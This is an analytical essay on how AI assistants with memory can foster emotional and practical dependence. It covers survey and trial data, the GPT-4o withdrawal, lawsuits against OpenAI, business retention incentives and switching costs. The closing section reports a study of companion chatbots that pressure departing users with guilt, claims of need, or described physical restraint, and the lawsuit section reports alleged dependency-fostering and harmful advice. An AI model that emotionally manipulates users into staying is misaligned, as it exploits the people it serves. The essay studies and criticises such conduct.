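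Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional support from AI commonly begins while someone is using a general-purpose assistant for a task. This differs from the usual picture of a lonely person who downloads a companion app. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email and starts complaining about the colleague, or prepares questions for a doctor and admits to being frightened. The assistant acknowledges the feeling or suggests a way to cope. They compare this to a friendship at work, which starts with a shared job and deepens when one person mentions something private. An assistant is also available when friends are asleep, and confiding in it carries less risk of embarrassment or of burdening someone.

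Shi and colleagues then argue that these moments change whom people turn to. The support is often better than expected, so people think more highly of AI support and choose it more readily next time. Friends are sometimes busy or distracted, and asking them begins to seem like more effort. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shape later ones. They warn that over the years people may put less into their human relationships.

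### How often tasks turn personal

Shi and colleagues cite two figures from 2025. In a nationally representative survey, about 25% of American users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. In reports on ChatGPT and Claude, emotional support made up about 3% of all interactions.

The two figures are consistent if many people seek support only occasionally. If the quarter of users who do so chatted as much as everyone else, about 12% of their chats would be emotional (3% ÷ 25%). This estimate is rough because the survey and the usage reports cover different groups of people.

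An average of one in eight would also hide large differences between users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for signs of emotion in more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. In a survey of 4,076 voice users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

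None of these figures shows how the emotional chats began. They would not distinguish someone who opens ChatGPT for comfort from someone who starts with an email and ends up seeking comfort. Shi and colleagues rely on *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) for evidence of how such chats begin. *My Boyfriend is AI* analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members, who discuss their relationships with AI partners, most often ones they have created in ChatGPT.

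Only 16.7% of the posts described how the relationship had started. Of these, about 61% described an unplanned start (10.2% of all posts) and 39% described a deliberate search for a companion (6.5% of all posts). Unplanned starts that began with practical work made up about 40% of the posts that gave an origin (6.6% of all posts), so they were about as common as deliberate searches.

Members also have a reason to say they never went looking for an AI partner. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that newcomers repeatedly stress this and try to head off the assumption that they are lonely or desperate. A language model sorted the posts, and a second model's labels agreed with it only moderately. The study also counted posts rather than people. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, found that only 45% of 5,504 posts in eight companion communities were about the poster's own relationship with a bot.

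The change can take years. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude were declaring their love for each other. "It just kind of happened," she told Tait. Her husband worked long hours, and her friends and family lived in another country.

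Using an assistant for tasks can lead to emotional support, and for some people it has led to companionship. It is still unclear whether most emotional support begins this way. The Reddit posts come only from people who ended up with a companion or were interested in having one, so they can't show how many people use an assistant to draft emails for years without confiding in it.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

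The main evidence that receiving support changes people's preferences comes from a randomised trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues ran for OpenAI and MIT and reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They gave people new ChatGPT accounts with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

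The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Participants given a personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for, while those given a non-personal one might ask for budgeting ideas.

At the start and end, participants said whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the trial, report the changes:

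| Topic of the daily chats | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Participant's choice | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Because the trial randomly assigned the type of conversation each participant had, it is good evidence that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more willing to do it again. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, but outside influences such as news about AI or the time of year would have affected all three groups, and the non-personal group barely changed.

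The trial gives less support to the idea that practical tasks lead people into emotional support unintentionally. The personal group discussed their lives because the researchers told them to. The non-personal group had practical tasks, a few of which resembled the situations Shi and colleagues describe. One prompt asked whether to confront a neighbour who was loud at night, and another had the participant rehearse a difficult talk with a colleague who kept missing deadlines. If such tasks easily turned into emotional support, this group's preferences should have shifted too, but they didn't. However, the 28 days may have included too few of these prompts to have an effect, and most participants presumably had no noisy neighbour. The participants who chose their own topics came closest to ordinary use, and their preferences shifted in the same direction as the personal group's, though by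 less.

Phang and colleagues, who also describe the trial, report that memory was on for everyone. ChatGPT's memory at the time consisted of saved notes, and the accounts started with none because they were new.

The trial had no group without memory, so it can't show what memory added. It does suggest that memory alone wasn't enough to change preferences, because the people who discussed non-personal topics also had it. Shi and colleagues nevertheless include memory among the features that can increase attachment, citing a book by Sherry Turkle and a study of whether people feel more attached to technology that has a gender. The two trials that varied memory, by Kirk and by Akbulut, found little or no effect on how close people felt.

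### Loneliness, heavy use and what people say about themselves

After the four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group that didn't chat with ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who chatted for longer did slightly worse on all four of the trial's main measures. For each standard deviation of extra daily time, emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and problematic use, such as failed attempts to cut down, was 0.04 points higher. Loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, and socialising was 0.05 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Nobody assigned people to chat for longer, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. The average participant spent about five minutes a day with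 ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, which is mild by the standards of the Reddit community.

The preference figures are based on what people said they would do. Someone who has spent a month discussing their life with ChatGPT may tick "AI" because the experience is fresh, then ring their sister when something goes wrong. They may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. The measure of socialising is also a questionnaire. It covers how many friends and relatives people have seen or heard from, how many they feel able to confide in and how many they could call on for help, but not whom they went to with a problem. The trial ended after 28 days, so it can't show whether the new preferences lasted.

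OpenAI's usage logs show no general drift towards emotional use. Phang and colleagues tracked heavy voice users for up to three months, measuring the share of each person's conversations that showed signs of emotion. For most people the share stayed flat or fell, and for a small group it rose. If every good experience made the next one more likely, we would expect it to rise for more people. But these users were already among the heaviest when the study began, so any shift may have come earlier. The logs also can't show whether people who confide more in ChatGPT confide less in friends.

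Some people instead move from an AI companion toward human relationships. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes a trucking manager in Oklahoma who took his ChatGPT companion on a Valentine's date in 2025, photographing the moon through a telescope in his back garden. A year later, he was spending Valentine's Day with his girlfriend. He still talked to the companion but had stopped taking it on dates, and he credited its advice with making him a better partner. His case shows that support from AI can lead people back to human relationships, though a single case doesn't refute an argument about averages.

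### Needing the assistant for practical things

A person can also depend on an assistant without confiding in it. The woman with the pension may have two years of letters, figures and deadlines in her assistant's memory. If she lost her account, she would have to reconstruct her case from her paper files and might miss an important deadline. She would be annoyed and perhaps worried, but a good copy of the assistant's records would solve most of the problem, and she could carry on with a different assistant or an accountant.

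A copy of the records would help Abbey less. She is a 45-year-old single mother, also interviewed by Jones, who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion, Lucian. Her case counts as dependence because she found her use hard to reduce. She was working with a therapist to cut her time with Lucian from 15 hours a day to eight. She also said that talking to Lucian had helped her recover from an abusive relationship.

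Most cases can be told apart by asking whether a copy of the records would be enough for the user. Practical reliance can also turn into dependence, for instance if the assistant holds the only record of someone's commitments, or if the person can no longer plan a week without it. Memory adds to this reliance with each detail it stores, because the user no longer keeps that detail elsewhere.

Practical reliance may explain an odd result in the trial. Among people who chatted for longer, those assigned non-personal topics reported more emotional dependence than those who chose their own. Yet the non-personal group's preference for human support hardly changed. At average levels of use, people assigned personal topics reported less emotional dependence than those who chose their own, although the personal-topic group's preference for human support had shifted the most.

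The questionnaire may be part of the explanation. One of its five statements is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." A user who relies on ChatGPT for budgets and recipes could agree with that without feeling any bond. Another refers to "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot becomes distant, which seems to describe emotional attachment rather than practical reliance. Fang and colleagues suggest that heavy users with practical topics may come to rely on the AI for decisions and lose confidence in their own. They didn't test this, and a simple first step would be to report the answers to each statement separately.

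### What users lost when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, the assistant's character can change overnight, even if the user's account stays the same. This happened to users of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in its place and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. It announced a second withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

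Jones reports that OpenAI made the second decision partly because it had found it hard to reduce the model's potential harms. OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but four people with AI companions told Semafor that users were mourning because those models communicated differently.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence. In one of these, a creative professional who had used the model as a business partner called its loss a huge blow. About 27% of all the posts expressed attachment, including almost half of those that described practical dependence.

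OpenAI could replace the model without deleting ChatGPT's saved memories, but many users didn't find a new model with the same memories a tolerable substitute. This suggests that they didn't care mainly about what ChatGPT knew about them. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another compared using the new model to meeting a new person. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) records that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". A Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the old model as warmer, "like a friend of my heart".

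*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that covers both withdrawals of GPT-4o. A language model sorted the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, allowing up to two per post. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 36.7% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 30.6% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies. Only 11.4% mentioned personalised help and shared history, the category that includes memory.

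These categories don't cleanly separate persona from memory. The 11.4% includes help with work and study, and some people who wrote about a continuing relationship may have been thinking of everything they had told the model. Of the posts about personalised help and shared history, 63% also gave the relationship as a reason.

Members of the Reddit community tried to save their companions by keeping logs of important conversations. They also had the old model describe its own way of speaking, then pasted the description into their custom instructions. One member said that such habits had carried a companion safely from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Another was grieving because her companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Apparently, stored text could carry part of a persona to a new model, which was enough for some users, but the rest of the persona depended on the model itself.

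Some people mourn when an AI loses its memory of them. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people in China who had an emotional bond with an AI. Of these, 33 spoke of distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory, and 25 described losing their shared history as a form of grief. The sample interview questions included how they would feel if the whole chat history disappeared and the AI no longer knew them, so some may have been describing an imagined loss. But a member of the Reddit community described a real one, writing "He has no memory left" after a glitch deleted most of a long conversation.

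The protests over GPT-4o show that losing a persona can hurt even when users can keep their records. We can't tell from the protests whether losing the records would hurt less, because these users still had theirs.

Some people protested for reasons other than grief. In Wu's collection, 29.3% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or fair treatment, and Lai found many paying customers who objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The protesters were also few compared with ChatGPT's users, who already numbered more than 400 million a week in early 2025. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, averaging almost ten posts each, and Lai's came from 381. Many people may have been upset without posting, and those who posted may have exaggerated for effect. Neither researcher followed the people behind the posts, so we don't know how many were still struggling a few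 months later, which would be better evidence of dependence than distress during one week in August.

### Allegations in court

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long use of GPT-4o, and some blame dependence on the model. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a complaint in which a teenager's parents allege that the model had features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency". They list persistent memory for personal details among these features, along with flattery, a humanlike manner and constant availability.

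Some lawsuits describe the same progression as Shi and colleagues. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, a Canadian mother alleges that her daughter began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and games consoles. Over the next 18 months, she says, her daughter came to confide in it about her relationships and her distress. Such accounts can show that the progression is possible, but not how common it is, because lawyers choose cases that ended in harm.

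By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated proceeding in California. Another, filed on 27 October, has joined them. Its allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Eight states have also filed suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). In response to several of the families, OpenAI has said that the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

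Even a verdict against OpenAI might not establish what part memory played. GPT-4o combined memory with warmth and a tendency to agree with users, and a court can find a product defective without determining how much each feature contributed.

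## What does a company gain when users keep coming back?

A company earns more from every paying user who stays, including someone who only wants help with spreadsheets. A small change in retention, the share of users still using a product after a given time, can be worth a lot of money. The families suing OpenAI allege that it designed GPT-4o to make people dependent, but a company can profit from continuity without anyone becoming dependent.

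### What one percentage point is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to an assistant at $20 a month, and 5% of those remaining leave each month. The company collects 1,000 payments in the first month, 950 in the second and about 903 in the third. By the time everyone has left, it has collected 20,000 payments, an average of 20 payments, or $400, per person. In general, if a share *c* of subscribers leaves each month, the average stay is 1/*c* months, so reducing the share from 5% to 4% lengthens the average stay from 20 months to 25 and raises revenue per subscriber to $500.

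Keeping one more subscriber in every hundred each month therefore raises revenue per subscriber by 25%, as much as raising the price from $20 to $25 would if nobody left because of it. For a company with ten million such subscribers, that adds $1 billion in revenue over the time they stay.

People who only wanted to try the product leave early, so subscribers still paying after a year are less likely to quit in any given month than new ones, with or without memory. If a company finds that users with two years of stored chats rarely leave, that doesn't prove the stored chats kept them.

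### Subscriptions, advertising and usage fees

Under a flat monthly fee, heavy use raises the company's computing costs without raising its revenue. Suppose a subscription is $20 a month, and an ordinary subscriber costs $5 a month to serve while a very heavy one costs $30. Five more months would earn the company $75 from the ordinary subscriber and lose it $50 on the heavy one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has compared an unlimited plan to "an unlimited electricity plan" and expects pricing to change, according to Mint's *OpenAI VP hints ChatGPT ‘unlimited’ era may be coming to an end*.

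For a flat-fee company, then, return visits may matter more than long chats. Its best customer opens the app often enough to keep paying but doesn't stay long. The woman with the complicated pension comes close to this. With memory, she spends less time on the assistant overall but opens it more often, and each visit reminds her that the subscription is useful. Her computing use falls less than her time does, because the product also has to send the stored information to the model.

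Advertising lets a company earn money from people who use its assistant for free, who otherwise cost it money unless they eventually subscribe. Each reply is a place to show an ad, so longer chats and more frequent visits can both bring in revenue. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives this as a reason to keep ads out of Claude, arguing that they would reward the company for the time people spend and for "how often they return". But ads don't reward all use equally, since an advertiser may pay more to reach one person who is choosing a washing machine than many who are chatting idly.

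Usage fees are based on how much computing a customer uses, and businesses pay most of them. The company earns more from heavy use as long as the price is above the cost. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports on the prospectus (S-1) that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue is largely based on consumption, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth in use could strain its finances. But customers who pay by usage can see what each job costs, and a rising bill may prompt them to stop. A persistent agent also makes usage depend less on visits, because it can run up charges while the user is asleep.

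Most companies combine these revenue models. OpenAI sells subscriptions, usage credits and ads. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes a wider move away from fixed per-user fees in the business market.

Returning users can also bring in other customers. In its prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". A sales funnel is the path from first trying a product to buying it, and Anthropic expects people who like Claude at home to recommend it at work. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that regular use could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that are "not yet fully understood".

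Keeping business customers is worth a lot of money. According to Sacra, an investor research site, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Sacra also reports a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which usually means that existing customers were paying about nine times as much as the same group had paid a year earlier. This figure combines the effects of customers leaving and customers buying more, and it is little evidence of how long an ordinary Claude subscriber stays or whether memory affects that.

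### Advertisements chosen from chats

ChatGPT can use stored memories to choose ads. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by August it had launched them in countries including the UK, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below replies on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, if a user turns ad personalisation off, the system chooses ads based on the current chat and basic details such as general location. If personalisation and memory are both on, ChatGPT "may save and use memories and reference recent chats when selecting an ad". Someone who mentioned a new puppy in March might see dog food ads in April. Users can also leave personalisation on but exclude past chats and memory.

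OpenAI gives advertisers totals such as views and clicks, but no chats, memories or names. It doesn't show ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and features. Temporary chats, which don't add to memory, also have no ads.

These limits protect people's privacy from advertisers, but OpenAI can still gain from knowing more about its users. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reports on the June upgrade to ChatGPT's background memory. Free accounts are also the ones that carry ads, so better memory there could help OpenAI choose ads. It could equally give free users better answers, and we can't tell from the timing which OpenAI cared about.

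Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads, posts and short videos on its platforms in most regions. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Users can't opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025), but Meta offers controls over the ads and posts they see.

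Meta says it doesn't show people ads based on chats about certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. As worded, this promise covers only ads, not other recommendations. A feed also has no natural end. A user may finish a chat about hiking boots in two minutes, then spend longer on Instagram because Meta used the chat to choose posts that interest them more.

### Leaving after two years

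A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has a reason to keep its users, and memory can make leaving harder. A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival. In 2003, the marketing researchers Burnham, Frels and Mahajan distinguished three types: procedural (mainly time and effort), financial (losses a person can count in money) and relational (the discomfort of losing part of one's identity or breaking a bond).

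Suppose a man has used one assistant for two years. It has notes on his diet, his daughter's exams and a half-written novel, and it calls him "Captain" because he once asked it to. The procedural costs of switching are transferring or retyping what the new assistant needs, correcting its mistakes, learning a new app, reconnecting his email and setting up his scheduled tasks again. The financial cost is small if he pays monthly, perhaps one $20 payment while he tries both products, but larger if he has paid for a year in advance. The relational cost is losing a familiar character and the sense that it has been there throughout his work on the novel, though this may be close to zero if he regards the assistant as a tool.

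Burnham and colleagues found that all three types of switching cost made people more inclined to stay with a provider, and that together they explained more of the variation in this intention than satisfaction did. People who used more of a provider's services also perceived higher switching costs. The same may be true of assistants, since someone who uses one for diet, exams and a novel would have to give a new assistant the background for all three.

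In *How procedural, financial and relational switching costs affect customer satisfaction*, Blut, Frennea and colleagues later combined 233 results covering more than 133,000 customers. Relational costs had the strongest association with both the intention to buy again and actually doing so. Satisfaction also matters less when relational costs are high, according to Rice Business' *What makes customers loyal*. People who like a company and its staff are more forgiving when something goes wrong.

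This work is about providers such as telephone and credit card companies, whose customers may have a bond with the people who serve them. An assistant's persona might produce a similar bond or a much weaker one. The findings are also only associations, since people who plan to stay with a company for other reasons may come to feel closer to it. But if the pattern holds for assistants, a user with a strong bond could tolerate worse answers for longer than other users would.

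Stored information can benefit users even when it makes switching assistants hard. Two years of notes can make the man's assistant more useful to him than a new one would be, and that is a sensible reason to stay. The difficulty of switching becomes a problem when he would prefer a rival but stays because moving is too much trouble.

### Moving memories to a rival

In March 2026, two companies released tools that reduce this trouble for people coming from other assistants. Anthropic released its tool first, on 2 March, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). The user pastes Anthropic's prompt into the old assistant and gives the answer to Claude. With this prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the user asks for personal details, projects, recurring topics, and any instructions or corrections about how to respond, in the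 user's own words where possible and without summarising.

Google followed on 26 March with a similar tool for Gemini. According to *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), it can carry over facts such as a sibling's name or where the user grew up. Users can also upload a ZIP file of their full chat history, then search the old conversations and continue them in Gemini.

The man with the novel could bring his notes, his drafts and the instruction to call him "Captain" to a new model. It would follow the instruction, but it would make different jokes and be blunt at different times. It could look up what the old assistant had said about chapter three, but that advice would have come from another product. This is probably enough for someone who mostly wants the novel finished, but the protests over GPT-4o suggest that it may not be enough for someone attached to the old assistant.

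The tools therefore reduce procedural costs the most and relational costs the least. If Blut and colleagues' findings apply to assistants, relational costs are the ones most closely linked to users staying. The tools are likely to help people who use an assistant for tasks more than people who have formed a bond with one.

Switching assistants still takes some work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists six steps for memories alone, and Android Authority notes that Gemini has no direct link to rival services, so users have to export everything by hand. At launch, Google excluded business accounts, people under 18, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, although Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later announced the tools for the UK. The old assistant also writes the summary, so it may leave things out or pass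 on mistakes. If its record wrongly says that a phone is still wet, Gemini or Claude will probably carry over the error.

A company with fewer users has a reason to make switching to its assistant easy. Google writes that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Anthropic made memory free the same day it launched its import tool, when it was trying "to hang on to new consumers", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) puts it. The memories that new users import can later give them a reason to stay.

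But import also weakens each company's hold on its users. Anyone can paste the prompt into Claude or Gemini and take the answer to another assistant. Copying memories doesn't delete the originals, so a user can try a rival for a month and return to an assistant that still has the old notes.

### From repeated information to a whole life

Companies used to sell memory mainly as a way to save typing. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, traces how their descriptions changed:

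| Date | Company | How it described memory |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | "saves you from having to repeat information" |
| February 2025 | Google | "no more starting over from scratch" |
| 4 April 2025 | Microsoft | "remembers not just what you said, but who you are" |
| 10 April 2025 | OpenAI (Sam Altman) | systems that "get to know you over your life" |
| 29 April 2025 | Meta | "built to get to know you" |

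Gaertner argues that companies first offered to remember information, then the user's self, and then the user's life. He considers this misleading because a friend who knows you also forgets and checks in, while a memory system keeps a log of what software has inferred. Google's demonstration of its import tool showed a block of text headed "User Onboarding Memory Log".

The change in pitch is real, but ChatGPT's memory had also grown well beyond its first short notes by April 2025, so the broader description partly reflected that growth. OpenAI also kept the older pitch. On the day its chief executive, Altman, wrote about a user's whole life, the notice inside ChatGPT still promised that users wouldn't have to "repeat yourself as often".

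In a podcast interview in December 2025, Altman linked memory to keeping users. He called personalisation "extremely sticky" and said that people love a model that gets to know them. He compared choosing an assistant to choosing a toothpaste, saying he had heard that most people pick one and keep it for life. The interviewer, Kantrowitz, concluded in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* that users could find it extremely hard to leave a ChatGPT with the kind of memory Altman described. Altman also said that consumers no longer mainly want a more intelligent model, so personalisation is one of the other ways companies can compete for them.

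As models become more alike, memory becomes more valuable as a way to stand out. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In an April 2025 post quoted by VentureBeat, the investor Allie K. Miller had already called memory "the moat", a business term for an advantage that competitors find hard to copy.

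Memory can also drive people away. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told his followers that he wouldn't turn on ChatGPT's new memory because he didn't want personal details or past chats to affect his work. Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes a software engineer in Utah who mentioned his divorce while planning a summer trip. He said ChatGPT then kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage for weeks and months. Even a company that wanted memory purely for retention would have to keep it from bringing up personal details where users don't want them.

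### The companies' reply and what outsiders could check

OpenAI says its interests match those of its users. In the August 2025 post that played down time spent as a measure of success, it also wrote that people whom ChatGPT helps will decide to "subscribe for the long haul". *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced OpenAI's plans for ads, again plays down time spent and says the company puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

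This reply addresses long chats better than return visits. A company that charges a flat fee already has a financial reason not to maximise the time users spend chatting, so the promise costs it little. Keeping the promise would be more impressive on plans with ads, where it could cost the company money. Neither statement rules out trying to increase how often people come back, which OpenAI says it tracks.

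It is reasonable for a company to track how often users return. People go back to a good dictionary because it helps, and users not coming back is an obvious sign of failure. But the number of returning users also rises when leaving becomes harder, so a company can't tell from that number whether people stay because they are satisfied or because switching is a nuisance.

Some people in the industry doubt that good intentions will survive advertising. The New Republic reports that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over the ads, arguing that the company risked repeating social media's focus on engagement. In March, OpenAI wrote that its ad test had shown "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it didn't publish the figures. Anthropic has turned down ads, which removes one incentive to encourage more use, and has written that the most useful conversation might be a short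 one. But it still has other incentives, since it earns more when customers use Claude more.

Even if a company gains from a design, it may have chosen the design for another reason. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, so a company that cared only about usefulness would probably build it too. Altman's remarks show that OpenAI knows personalisation helps it keep users, but not that its staff ever preferred a version of memory that kept more users over one that served them better.

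Outsiders can check some of this by comparing policies over time. Naidu (2025) does so in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms. Naidu found that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers people's prompts to Meta's AI, the replies, and what other users tell the AI about them. Researchers could also give two ChatGPT accounts the same history, let only one use memory for ads, and compare the ads that appear. To test portability, they could move a known list of facts from one assistant to another and count how many arrive.

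Outsiders can't see how a company decides what to release, which would be the most useful evidence. Software companies commonly give different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compare the results. If records showed that a company chose one version of memory because people returned more often, even though they finished no more tasks and liked it no better, that would be strong evidence that it designed the feature to keep users coming back. Records of the company rejecting such a version would support its defence.

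Independent auditors could ask for these records. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular audits of AI advertising systems, but auditing only ads would miss features that make money through subscriptions. Courts can also order companies to hand over internal documents. Share offerings reveal less about individual features, and Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to delay its own until 2027.

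## How much does an assistant that remembers resemble a companion app?

Companion apps and general-purpose assistants both gain when users come back, and many of both now remember their users. The table compares typical products, but the two kinds overlap. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), for example, discusses a companion inside the app for Grok, xAI's general-purpose assistant.

| Feature | Companion apps | General-purpose assistants with memory |
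|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Friendship, romance or emotional support | Help with tasks, from drafting emails to booking trips |
| Memory | Personal details and shared history | Notes, summaries of past chats and, with permission, email and calendars |
| Persona | A named character, often with a face and an invented life | Usually the product's own name and tone; for Muse and dots, a name and look the user can choose |
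| Claims of feeling or need | Common, including love, jealousy and fear of abandonment | Vary widely between models |
| Messages sent first | Some send affectionate or jealous notifications | Mostly reminders, results and updates |
| Response to a goodbye | Often an appeal to stay | Sometimes an offer of more help; no audit like the one for companion apps |
| Source of income | Subscriptions, in-app purchases and ads | Subscriptions, usage fees and ads |
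| What users mostly do | Talk to a character for company | Practical tasks; about 3% of chats involve emotional support |

Assistants that remember and companion apps differ little in their memory or in how they make money. They differ more in whether the chatbot claims to need the user and in what it does when the user tries to leave.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a ready-made goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people checked the apps' replies for emotional pressure to stay.

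PolyBuzz pressured departing users to stay in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The chatbots most often complained that the user was leaving too soon. They also claimed to suffer when left alone, hinted at a selfie the user hadn't seen, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental wellness, never pressured users to stay.

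The apps' sources of income don't explain this ranking well. Chai carried ads, as PolyBuzz and Talkie did, but had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish was the only app that sold no premium extras, which fits the idea that incentives matter, but it also had a different purpose from the rest. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so those rates partly depend on which characters were chosen.

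Memory doesn't explain the pressure either. The researchers opened a new account or started a fresh conversation each time so that nothing would carry over, and the apps still tried to keep people from leaving after only four messages.

To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The plain goodbye was worded differently in that experiment.

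| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Extra seconds in the chat (average) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
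| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." In Schegloff and Sacks's terms, Jessie withholds the second goodbye, so the user has to answer again or leave the conversation unfinished. The paper describes the increase in engagement as up to 14 times. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone continued after a plain goodbye. People stayed about 80 seconds longer.

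Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Greater enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening.

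The researchers paid these participants for their time and told them to say goodbye. Someone who needed to be somewhere else might leave at once. The experiment also measured only the rest of one chat, so it doesn't show that such replies make people come back the next day.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats before the goodbye. The hint worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on much shared history, though a ten-minute difference is weak evidence about what happens after two years.

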